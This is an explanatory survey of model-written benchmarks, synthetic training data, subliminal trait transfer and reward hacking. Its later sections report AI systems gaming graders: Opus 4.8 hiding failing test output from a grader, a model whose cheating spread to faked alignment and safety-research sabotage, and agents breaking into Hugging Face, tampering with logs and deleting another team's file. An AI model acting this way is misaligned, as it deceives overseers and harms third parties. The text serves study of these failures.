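GPT-5.6 Sol beats the older GPT-5.5 by eight points on tasks written by Opus 4.8, but trails GPT-5.5 by six on its own tasks. Opus 4.8 leads Sonnet 5 by one point on GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks, but trails Sonnet 5 by eight on its own. A benchmark built this way can reveal the weaknesses of the model that wrote it, but it is unsuitable for comparing that model with others. Each question cost between $22 and $114 to generate.

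### Accepting a benchmark without human labels

At Meta, the agent runs four models on a whole set of tasks to decide whether the set is good enough, which doesn't require a person to judge any individual task. The researchers group the models by expected ability, based on their release order and public results. Each model's pass rate must be at least five percentage points higher than that of every model in a lower group, and all pass rates must be between 10% and 85%.

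If a set fails, the agent tries to repair it. It first selects different code changes, then presents them differently, and adjusts the pass mark last. It may not alter the grader or the expected order of the models, because it could then meet the requirements by adjusting the measurement. In one set, Claude Opus 4.7 passed 70% of the tasks and Sonnet 4.6 passed 68%. The agent switched to larger code changes, and the gap grew to eight points.

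Because the agent keeps revising the benchmark until it gives the expected result, the benchmark could end up fitted to the models used to build it. To check for this, Shahidi and colleagues tested five finished benchmarks on new tasks, with models and settings not used to build them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and the older GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%. Opus 4.7 passed 60.6% at high reasoning effort and 54.4% at low effort. Both differences are statistically significant and in the expected direction, so the benchmarks measure more than the quirks of the models used to build them.

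The checks are less informative about the grader. Shahidi and colleagues tried several deliberately bad graders, including one that read only the model's account of its work and never the code. It failed the checks because it passed too much of the work (90 to 96%). But it ranked the models correctly, and with a pass mark of 94 out of 100 it would have met the requirements. The researchers had relaxed those requirements in advance because the experiment's 52 tasks were too few for even the real grader to meet the five-point margin. Since a grader that never read the code could rank the models correctly, a correct ranking is weak evidence that the individual verdicts are correct. The checks also miss vague tasks that lower every model's score by the same amount.

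The agent can also misread its own results. During development, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0% because the software had an invalid name for the model. The agent took the score as a sign that the model lacked ability and lowered the pass mark from 80 to 60. The team accepted the benchmark and later had to withdraw it. The agent now has to confirm that a model actually ran before interpreting its score, and a person reviews every decision to accept or reject a benchmark.

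Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents more freedom in *EVALBUILDER* and got worse results. Five agents each had 16 hours to build a cheap substitute for an expensive benchmark, using about 50 new questions. They did this once for Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests command-line tasks, and once for SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repairs. The agents saw the original scores and transcripts of seven models, and could rewrite both the questions and the verifier as often as they liked. The researchers then collected new answers from those seven models and three others that the agents had not seen, and counted how often the substitute and the original ranked two models in the same order.

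The best substitute for Terminal-Bench agreed with the original on 68.9% of pairs, and the best for SWE-bench agreed on 61.9%. A coin toss would agree on about half, and only five of the ten substitutes did better than that. In six of the ten, the spread of scores was less than half as wide as in the original, which makes real differences between models harder to see.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro built a substitute for SWE-bench that agreed with the original on 14 of 20 pairs of models the agent had seen, but on only 3 of 22 pairs that included a new model. GLM-5.2 tried seven ways of weighting its scores and chose one that raised agreement on the visible models from 65% to 75%. When Zhu and colleagues collected new answers, the benchmark GLM-5.2 submitted agreed on only 55% of the same pairs. Such tuning fits the benchmark to a few known scores, which is why Meta does not let its agent change the grader.

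Meta's agent also had an easier job. It started from real work with a reference solution. Shahidi and colleagues tested only two comparisons, each on about 550 tasks, while Zhu and colleagues tried to rank ten models with about 50 invented questions. Still, a team that builds a benchmark either way should keep some models out of the process and check whether the benchmark ranks them sensibly.

### How many tasks survive human review

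For SkillGenBench, people inspected 678 candidate tasks and kept 187, or 27.6%. A task had to be moderately difficult, clearly specified and objectively gradable, with test cases that covered unusual inputs and did not give away the answer. Common faults were missing descriptions of the output, conflicting requirements, tests that covered only ordinary inputs, and checks that failed over trivial details. The reviewers sent faulty tasks back for revision if they could be fixed and discarded the rest.

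By contrast, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* that over 90% of the test cases their agent generated for Merlin-Bench, a benchmark of 100 cases, were ready to use. Reviewers replaced the rest to make the collection more varied. The whole process took four to five days, including one or two days of human review.

The main reason for the difference is probably the kind of check. In Merlin-Bench, a model has to prove to a verifier that a mathematical claim is true. One such claim is that two networks have different structures, meaning that no relabelling of their points would make them identical. The verifier secretly picks one of the networks and shuffles its labels, and the model must identify which one it was. If the structures differ, a capable model can always do this. If they are the same, the model can only guess, with a one in two chance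 of being right. The verifier repeats the test 24 times, so the chance of passing by luck is 1 in 2²⁴, or about one in 17 million. For the refund program, by contrast, no calculation can show that the test cases reflect what the shop's manual means.

The Merlin-Bench cases also belong to only 15 families of problems, and the cases in a family share the same kind of verifier. Once reviewers trust that kind of verifier, they have less to check in each new case. SkillGenBench, by contrast, needs a new specification and new tests for every task.

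The reviewers also applied different criteria. People saw a Merlin-Bench case only after a reference solution had passed formal verification, so Shu and colleagues had them concentrate on whether the automatic checks were valid and the cases meaningful. SkillGenBench's reviewers rejected a task if it failed any of five requirements. The two percentages therefore don't show that one agent writes tasks three times as well as the other. A team that wants to spend less on review should choose tasks whose answers a program can check exactly, and expect to discard or rewrite many tasks that depend on interpreting a text.

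### When models rate the tasks

Model graders can also review tasks, and they often rate model-written ones higher. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol rate tasks from one to five for verifiability (whether the question has a single, checkable answer), usefulness to science, and fitness for testing agents. The table shows the average of the three ratings, with verifiability in brackets.

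| Author of the tasks | Computational biology | Materials science | Clinical imaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.18 (2.43) | 2.54 (4.76) | 2.23 (2.38) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 3.93 (3.08) | 3.87 (3.49) | 3.07 (2.99) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.28 (4.08) | 4.06 (3.93) | 4.02 (3.60) |

The two models that graded the tasks also wrote the generated ones. Self-preference doesn't explain the result, because Opus rated GPT-5.6 Sol's tasks higher than its own in all three fields. But both models may give higher ratings to tasks written in a model's style, and their agreement doesn't rule that out.

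The choice of criteria also affects the average scores. A task scores highly for fitness if it requires planning, tools and several steps of interpretation, and the agents were instructed to write tasks like that. The human-written materials questions, which come from a benchmark about using a particular kind of software, scored only 1.39 for fitness. They scored much higher than the generated tasks on verifiability, the criterion that matters most for a reliable score, but the average doesn't show this.

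The graders saw each question and its data files but not the reference answer, so their ratings can't show whether that answer is right. In an older example, from 2024, GPT-4o mini gave the model-written safety questions from the collection by Perez and colleagues an average of 8.1 out of 10 and the human-written ones 7.2, even though the model-written questions included the two topics with reversed answer keys.

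Models that had no part in writing the reference answers provide better evidence of whether those answers are right. GPT-6 Astra, which is newer than both models that wrote the tasks, matched the reference answer in 96% of its attempts at GPT-5.6 Sol's biology and materials tasks. Claude Opus 5, from a different company, matched it in 89% of its attempts at the biology tasks and 93% at the materials tasks. Two models are unlikely to make the same mistake on most tasks, so most of these answers are probably right. On the clinical imaging tasks that Opus 4.8 wrote, no model matched more than 82.6% of the answers. Tasks where no model matches the reference answer may be very hard or have a wrong reference answer, so an expert with time to check only a few tasks should start with those.

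## Generating and filtering training data with models

A team that can write tasks and grade the answers automatically can also train a model on the answers that pass. Anthropic trained its June 2026 models partly on synthetic data from other models, and cleaned the training data by classifying it automatically and removing duplicates.

Suppose the shop from the refund example wants a small, cheap model to replace the expensive one that answers its customers. The work starts with *seed prompts*, such as 500 real refund requests, and a model may write variations on them. The seeds limit what the data can cover, so if none of them involves a gift card, the finished data probably won't either. The expensive model, called the *teacher*, then answers each prompt several times, and a grader sorts the answers. The grader can keep every answer above a pass mark, or only the best one for each prompt.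 It can also pair a good answer with a worse one for preference training, which makes the small model more likely to produce answers like the better one.

Software then removes near-identical conversations, because each extra copy gives the same example more weight in training. It also removes anything that appears in the shop's tests, since the new model could otherwise pass by remembering the answers. A search for shared passages finds exact copies but can miss a test question that a model has reworded. The small model, called the *student*, trains on what is left.

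### Harder tasks need a stricter grader

Suppose the teacher produces 1,000 candidate answers, half of them correct, and the grader passes 96% of the correct answers and fails 90% of the wrong ones. The grader keeps 480 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so 9% of the 530 training examples are wrong. On harder questions, where only 100 of the 1,000 candidates are correct, the same grader keeps 96 correct answers and 90 wrong ones, so 48% of the 186 training examples are wrong.

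The grader is as accurate as before, but there are now nine wrong candidates for every correct one. To bring wrong answers back down to 9% of the kept data, it would have to pass only about 1.1% of wrong candidates instead of 10%. The table adds a much stricter grader and the lenient one from the section on measuring errors.

| Grader | 500 of 1,000 candidates correct | 100 of 1,000 candidates correct |
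|---|---|---|
| Passes 96% of correct answers, fails 25% of wrong ones | Keeps 855, 44% wrong | Keeps 771, 88% wrong |
| Passes 96%, fails 90% | Keeps 530, 9% wrong | Keeps 186, 48% wrong |
| Passes 96%, fails 99% | Keeps 485, 1% wrong | Keeps 105, 9% wrong |

A low overall error rate can hide a high error rate on hard questions. Suppose 500 of the candidates answer easy questions and 90% of them are correct, while the other 500 answer hard questions and 10% are correct. The middle grader again keeps 530 answers, of which 9% are wrong. But 45 of the 50 wrong answers are among the 93 answers to hard questions, so nearly half of those 93 are wrong. Hard questions have also shrunk from half of the candidates to 18% of the training data, so the student gets little practice on them.

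Grading every answer twice and keeping only those that pass both times would help if the mistakes were independent. A pool with 100 correct candidates would then be left with about 92 correct answers and 9 wrong ones. But a grader that applies the refund policy incorrectly will pass the same wrong answers again, and Kohli's panel showed that models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. A quick check is to have someone who knows the policy read 50 of the hard examples that the grader kept. With the middle grader, about 24 of them would be wrong.

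### Agents that build practice environments

An agent trained by reinforcement learning needs environments to practise in, and people build these slowly. τ²-bench, the public test with the flight-booking problem, has only three. In *Agent World Model*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to build 1,000 environments in five steps.

1. The model writes short descriptions of apps and websites, such as an online shop, starting from 100 popular site names. A classifier keeps those that involve creating and changing records. Software removes near-duplicates and limits how many can come from one category.
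2. For each app, the model writes ten tasks that a user might want done. It leaves out logging in and anything that depends on clicking through pages.
3. It works out which database tables the tasks require, and fills them with sample records so that every task is possible from the start.
4. It designs the tools that an agent may use, then writes the code behind them. The average environment has 35 tools and about 2,000 lines of code.
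5. For each task, it writes code that compares the database before and after an agent's attempt.

The pipeline runs each new part and returns any error message to the model, which gets up to five attempts to fix the code. More than 85% of parts ran on the first try. With GPT-5 writing the code, all stages together cost about $57 per 100 samples, so 1,000 environments cost well under $1,000. To keep the cost down, Wang and colleagues accepted errors in up to 10% of cases at each stage.

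Code can run without errors and still be wrong. For example, if the refund tool in a simulated shop returns a confirmation but never changes the database, every correct attempt at a refund will fail a check of the database. Wang and colleagues therefore gave the final decision to a model grader, which receives the database comparison and the transcript and can return "environment error". They found this more robust than checking with code alone, although it reintroduces the errors that model graders make.

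A training environment can also contain the answer to its own task. During training, Anthropic's June models found reference solutions in leftover build files and in the history of code changes.

According to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026), *Scale-SWE* uses separate agents to build the environment, write the tests and describe the problem. In *CLI-Gym*, agents deliberately break a working computer system. Like the errors planted to test graders, this damage has a known correction, because the system's earlier state shows what a repair should achieve.

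The difficulty of the tasks has to suit the agent in training. If its attempts at a task all fail or all succeed, they earn the same reward and the agent learns nothing from comparing them. *Envs-FORGE* (2026) measures how often the current model solves a seed task before choosing how to change it. *SPADE* (2026) trains the agent that designs the environments together with the agent that practises in them. Harder tasks also need stricter checks, because the agent fails more often and each failure could be wrongly rewarded. If an agent succeeds in one attempt out of ten and the check passes 10% of failures, almost half of the rewards go to failed attempts.

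### Evidence that synthetic data improves models

Agents trained only in Wang and colleagues' synthetic environments also did well on three tests of tool use that were not used to design those environments.

Synthetic text can replace human text in the first stage of training, when a model learns language and general knowledge. *It's All Training* (2026) describes models trained entirely on synthetic text and shows that 50,000 Wikipedia articles are enough source material for that text. In every size class, these models had the highest FActScore, a measure of how many of a model's factual statements a reference source supports. Their lead may come partly from the choice of test, since FActScore normally checks statements against Wikipedia. They needed 10 to 140 times fewer tokens (words or pieces of words) than the comparison models. One of them declined to answer questions about 67% of the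 people and things its source material did not cover, while a similar model trained on web text declined for 7%.

Synthetic text is also useful as a supplement to web text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) starts with 200 million tokens of web text and adds text generated by Llama 3.1 8B. With all three ways of generating the added text, the trained model predicted text better than one trained on the web data alone. The gain was larger for a model with 1.5 billion parameters than for one with 300 million. Using more capable generators eventually stopped helping.

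These comparisons are realistic because developers often can't get more human text of the same quality. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) states that the supply no longer keeps up with what the largest models need, and uses synthetic data to help models learn more from limited human writing.

### Preference leakage

If GPT-4o writes the shop's training conversations and later grades the student, it may reward the student for using the style it learned from GPT-4o. Filtering out bad conversations may not prevent this, because every conversation may be good. This problem is called preference leakage. It is related to self-preference, except that the grader favours another model's answers instead of its own.

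Li et al. tested whether models favor students trained on their own answers when acting as judges. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts, and a separate copy of a small model, the student, was trained on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the students against each other. The leakage score compares how often a judge picks its own student with how often the other judge picks that student. If GPT-4o and Gemini each give their own student 60% of the wins and the other's student 40%, the score is 20%.

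For students based on Mistral 7B, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. Students based on the larger Qwen 2.5 14B showed a similar pattern. The result for GPT-4o and Llama doesn't prove that those two judges are fair. If both give higher ratings to the same style, they favour the same student, and a score based on their disagreement can't detect that shared bias.

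Li et al. then changed one condition at a time, using GPT-4o, Gemini and the Mistral students.

| Condition | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| The judge wrote the training answers | 23.6% |
| A model trained on the judge's answers wrote them | 19.3–22.3% |
| A model from the same series wrote them | 8.9% |
| A model from the same company but another series wrote them | 2.8% |
| The judge only chose the better of two answers for preference training | 5.2% |
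| The judge's answers served as examples in the prompt, without training | −2.7% |

When Li et al. mixed the synthetic answers with human writing, the score fell in proportion to the synthetic share, and even small shares lowered it. The score was lowest for questions with one definite answer, such as mathematics problems.

The judges did about no better than chance at recognising answers from their own student models, so telling a judge to ignore authorship can't do much. In a separate test with human labels, telling the judge to avoid bias made the problem slightly worse. Adjusting the judge's scores with a labelled sample worked best, cutting the measured bias from 17.8 to 7.3. In another experiment, rewriting the students' answers in a neutral style roughly halved the leakage score for GPT-4o and Gemini. Choosing a grader unrelated to the teacher can avoid much of the problem, if the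 teacher's developer has disclosed where its training data came from.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered that a student model can pick up a teacher model's preferences from data unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment. Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and filtered out any reference to owls. A copy of the model trained on the numbers then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers with harmful tendencies also passed those on.

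Gisler and colleagues repeated the experiment with ordinary sentences. They told a teacher model to love dolphins and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on other subjects. A grader discarded every paraphrase that scored 0.95 or less out of 1 for faithfulness, and another grader rejected only about 2% of the rest. Even so, the student's preference for dolphins was 19 points higher than that of a student trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effect was almost as large, at 18 points, when the sentences insulted dolphins. It varied a lot between animals and was 11 points for eagles but about 2 for wolves.

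*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. Telling the teacher to love owls shifts its activations in a particular direction and slightly changes the numbers it writes. A student that starts as the same model can predict those numbers better by learning the same shift, and the preference for owls comes with it. When Blank and colleagues removed the shift while the teacher was writing, nearly all of the effect disappeared. The explanation also accounts for why the effect rarely passes between different models, since the shift that means "owl" in the teacher has a different meaning in another model.

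In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found subliminal learning only with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on instead of all the model's weights. The effect was weak if the add-on was too small or too large, and vanished when they trained the whole model. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one setting, a student named the wolf in 50.4% of answers when this prompt was the same as in training, but in only 12.9% without it. The untrained model named the wolf in 8.9%. These limits may not apply everywhere. Cloud and colleagues found the effect more consistently through OpenAI's training service, and OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models.

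A trait can also survive several rounds of training. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a model to prefer owls and passed the preference down three chains of ten students, each student trained only on numbers its predecessor generated. The first students mentioned owls in 55.6% of answers to questions about choosing an animal, and the tenth in 21.1%. The original model, before any owl training, mentioned them in none of 300 answers. Vo and colleagues picked two of the three chains because much of their teachers' output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait sooner. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth students stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted in the owl direction. A team that tests a student under only one prompt could therefore miss the trait.

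Filtering training data can introduce a trait into a model without adding any new text. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 740,000 existing pairs of better and worse answers. For each pair, the experiment measured how much an instruction to be sycophantic strengthened a small model's preference for the better answer. Training on 25,000 pairs selected using this measure made student models more sycophantic than training on a random selection did. Someone reading the selected pairs one by one would see only the original data. The effect also appeared when the student was a different model from the one used to select the pairs, so using unrelated models is not a complete defence.

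Most defences require knowing which trait to look for. Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence against the dark arts of distillation*, avoid this by training the same student model separately on several datasets from one teacher. A hidden trait should change the student's weights in nearly the same way each time, while the changes needed for each task vary. The method therefore looks for a change that is large on average but varies little:

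estimated trait direction = S⁻¹ × average weight change

where S is the covariance matrix of the weight changes, a measure of how they vary across the datasets. Exaggerating the change in this direction makes the student bring up the trait in unrelated answers, so a person can identify it. In tests with animal preferences, Egan and colleagues found the traits and suppressed them with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The formula always produces some direction, even if there is no trait, so someone still has to look at what it does.

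### Rare cases that disappear

If one refund request in 1,000 involves a deceased customer's account, a random sample of 1,000 refund conversations has about a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of containing none. A student model trained on a sample without any may never generate such a case, so the next student, trained on the first one's output, can't learn it from there. Because each conversation can still be flawless, only a count of the different kinds of request would reveal the loss.

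In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) gave the name model collapse to the degradation that occurs when each model is trained on the previous model's output. Rare cases disappear first, and after enough rounds the output looks little like the original data. They trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated this. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original data in each round, performance fell only slightly.

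In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues replied that developers normally add new data to the old data instead of replacing it. They trained several small models on short children's stories to compare the two practices. The table shows the models' prediction error on held-out stories (lower is better).

| Model | Round 1 | Round 4, new data replaces old | Round 4, new data added to old |
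|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9 million parameters | 1.82 | 2.39 | 1.74 |
| Llama 2, 12 million | 2.06 | 2.72 | 1.94 |
| Llama 2, 42 million | 1.90 | 2.52 | 1.76 |
| Llama 2, 126 million | 1.71 | 2.23 | 1.59 |

The larger amount of data doesn't explain the difference. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues gave GPT-2 an equally large dataset of only the latest model's stories, its error still rose to 2.18.

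They also proved the result for a simple linear model. If each round's data replace the last, the error after *n* rounds is *n* times the error of the first round. If the data accumulate, the factor is

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64. The result was less clear for a model that generates pictures of faces. Its error kept rising slowly even with accumulated data, and details such as glasses became rarer.

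*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches the opposite conclusion, that mixing in real data doesn't generally prevent collapse unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. Much of the disagreement is over what "model collapse" means, and *Position* (2025) counts eight definitions in the literature. Gerstgrasser and colleagues mean an error that grows without limit, while *Strong Model Collapse* counts a lasting disadvantage compared with real data alone, so both can be right. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that a model trained on accumulated data can end up worse than one trained only on real data. For a team that has already used all its real data, it is more useful to know whether adding synthetic data beats adding nothing, and in the 2026 studies it did.

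The shop can therefore keep its original conversations in every round, and compare how often each kind of request occurs before and after filtering. Filtering can also bring in knowledge that the student lacks, if the grader has it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that retraining on verified data improves the model early on, but that in the long run the model converges to the verifier's knowledge. If the verifier is biased, the model ends up with the same bias, however many rounds of new data it gets.

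## When a model is trained or selected to please its grader

A team usually measures a grader's error rates on ordinary outputs, such as a random sample of the refund agent's conversations. Even if those rates are correct, they can mislead the team once it selects high-scoring outputs or trains a model to produce more of them. An answer can score high because it is good or because the grader made a mistake in its favour, and selecting or training for high scores favours both kinds of answer.

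### Picking the best of many answers

Suppose a grader's score is the answer's true quality plus an error. Suppose also that quality and error are independent, and that each follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the score is √(1² + 1²), or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is about 2.51 standard deviations above the average, so the highest-scoring of 100 answers gets about 2.51 × 1.41, or 3.5.

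Quality and error vary equally, so on average each accounts for half of a high score. The winning answer is about 1.8 units better than average, and the grader overrates it by about the same amount. A perfect grader would have picked an answer 2.5 units better than average.

Choosing by score still beats choosing at random, and if the errors are normally distributed, the result keeps improving as the number of answers grows. That changes if the errors have heavy tails, meaning that huge errors are rare but far more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains a trick that raises its score above that of any answer without one. The trick is unrelated to quality, and tricks vary so much in size that the answer with the biggest one always gets the highest score.

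| Answers to choose from | Winner's score, normal errors | Winner's true quality, normal errors | Chance that a trick wins, if 1 answer in 1,000 has one | Winner's true quality, with tricks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1% | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 63% | 0.8 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | over 99.9% | 0.0 |

With 10,000 answers, the top-scoring one is almost always a trick and is no better than an answer picked at random, so the entire gain from choosing among 100 answers is lost. The grader could still have passed its accuracy check, because a random sample of 200 answers has only an 18% chance of containing a trick.

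### Training against a rubric

Choosing among finished answers can only pick out tricks those answers already contain, while reinforcement learning also makes the tricks more common, as with the unpaid refunds in the first section. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits a model grader's score into the true reward, a bias and random noise. The noise largely cancels out over a long training run, but a bias, such as a preference for long or flattering answers, rewards the same feature every time, so the model can learn to produce that feature. The paper defines reward hacking as training in which the bias's average contribution to the score keeps growing.

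Leo Gao and colleagues measured the effect in 2022 with reward models, which learn from examples to predict how much people would like an answer. They optimised answers against one reward model and used another as the gold standard. According to *RubricArmor* (2026), optimising beyond a certain point lowered the gold-standard score.

Developers now often get the reward from a model that grades answers against a rubric. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the same thing happens in this setup. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and science questions. In each subject, one training run used a weak grader, GPT-4o mini, and another used a stronger one, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models from different companies regraded the answers, but the training did not use the panel's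 verdicts.

Before training, the weak grader agreed with the panel on 83% of criteria for the model's medical answers, and the strong grader agreed on 92%. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training grader newly marked as satisfied and counted how many of these passes all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader | Subject | New passes rejected by the whole panel |
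|---|---|---|
| Weak | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | Medicine | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Strong | Science | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The starting figures probably look worse than the grader's ordinary error rate because a weak grader gives inconsistent verdicts on borderline criteria, and each change to a pass counts as a new pass. The increase in these figures is better evidence of reward hacking. While the weak grader's scores rose steeply, the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The model trained with the strong grader was still improving at the end. Larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, showed the same pattern when trained against the weak grader.

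Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly passed criteria by cause and found three kinds of mistake, each about a third of the cases. The grader passed an answer that met only part of a criterion, credited a point the answer never stated, or accepted something on the right topic that wasn't what the criterion required. The weak grader made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, but the three kinds occurred in nearly the same proportions. A team could therefore prevent some of these mistakes by writing criteria that each require only one thing.

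A better grader can't make up for a criterion missing from the rubric. Even when the model was trained with the strong grader, judges who used the rubric preferred its answers, while judges who graded without the rubric preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that rubrics which mostly check whether something is present lead a model to add more claims, but their evidence is only correlational.

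### Noticing the problem during training

The training grader's own score cannot serve as a warning. In all four main runs of that study, it peaked at or near the end, even in the two runs where the panel's score had peaked much earlier.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model's answers every 20 training steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. A constant gap between the two graders' scores may only mean that one is stricter. If the gap widens during training, the model is probably learning to exploit the training grader. Humans need to check the second grader too, because the model may be learning to exploit a bias that both graders share.

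Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a warning sign that doesn't require a second grader. They have the model write answers while it can see the rubric, then compare how likely it is to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two probabilities move closer together as the model learns what the rubric requires. In their four runs, this measure had correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score and peaked within 100 steps of it. A team could use it to decide when to stop training.

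Other remedies change the reward. *Rubric Dropout* randomly leaves out some criteria at each step so the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* repairs faults in the rubric before training and can be combined with such methods.

### Grader awareness in Claude Opus 4.8

A model can exploit a grader without reasoning about it, because training rewarded a habit that earns high scores. Some models also reason about the grader explicitly. For the May 2026 system card on Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic had an older model summarise several hundred thousand transcripts from training. In about 0.1% of the episodes, Opus 4.8 reasoned in writing about how to please a grader in ways that went against the point of the task. It sometimes guessed what a hidden test would catch and chose its answer accordingly, or submitted an answer that its own reasoning had shown to be wrong.

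Some of these tasks never mentioned a grader. In one, a user wanted a lesson to go live on a date that had already passed. Opus 4.8 could have checked the date with the user, but it reasoned about whether the grader's clock might show an earlier date. The examples Anthropic published come from fairly early in training, and the company saw no clear cases of such reasoning in the final model.

Written reasoning may leave things out, so Anthropic also looked at the model's activations. It sampled tens of thousands of training episodes and picked 50 random points in each. A tool translated the activations at those points into short descriptions, and a Claude model judged whether each description was about a grader. In about 5% of episodes, the activations showed awareness of a grader that neither the prompt nor the model's text had mentioned. In about 0.5% of episodes, the model also seemed to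 be adapting its behaviour to game the grader.

The three percentages are hard to compare. The 0.5% includes episodes whose prompts did mention grading, many of which may be harmless, so it isn't a subset of the 5%. Anthropic thinks the 5% may be too low because the tool read only a few points in each episode, but it is unsure how accurate the classifiers are. Both figures are averages over training and may not describe the released model. Anthropic does not trust the method to give precise rates, but it concludes that reading a model's stated reasoning may not be enough to detect this kind of awareness.

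Anthropic found no sign that the trend had made the model behave worse. In its tests, Opus 4.8 made fewer misleading claims about its own work than earlier models did. However, Claude Mythos Preview, which reviewed a draft of the assessment, pointed out that there was no test specifically for gaming of the training process. Anthropic agreed that it would ideally have better measurements.

During internal use, Opus 4.8 gamed a model grader that read the most recent 400 kilobytes of the transcript and told Opus to keep going if tests were failing. Opus decided that the failing tests were a poor measure of the quality of its work and opened the script that produced the message. It then stopped writing the word "failed" and produced enough clean output to push the earlier failures out of the part of the transcript the grader read. Anthropic describes such attempts as very rare.

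### When cheating spreads

In an experiment published in November 2025, an Anthropic team taught a model about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in some of Anthropic's real coding environments where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways the training had never rewarded, such as pretending to share its developers' goals, cooperating with malicious users and trying to sabotage safety research. Ordinary safety training with chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

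Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, using a wider variety of situations in safety training, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The last, called inoculation prompting, prevented the wider misbehaviour, though the model still cheated on the tasks. A likely explanation is that a model that cheats with permission does not learn to act like one that breaks rules. Because the model has still practised cheating, the method works best as a backup for environments with undiscovered faults.

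In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. They directed much of their effort at the scoring system, and their main motive seemed to be learning how the test scored them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) explains that OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate at its offices for a total of six days. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and that about 700 had joined the attack.

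Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, wrote in a summary that the agents spent days trying to make the scorer accept false solutions and tried to tamper with logs. noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed, which is a serious problem for anyone who relies on transcripts to check whether a score is genuine. A model that had learned to prioritise its score over the task would act in a similar way, but the incident doesn't prove that training against graders caused the behaviour.

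### How often current models cheat

The security company Gray Swan tests how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary (Faisal, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, 2026). In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in shared storage and deleted a large file that another team was still using. The table adds figures from a Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026).

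| Model | Runs with cheating | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% | InternetUA |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | Faisal |

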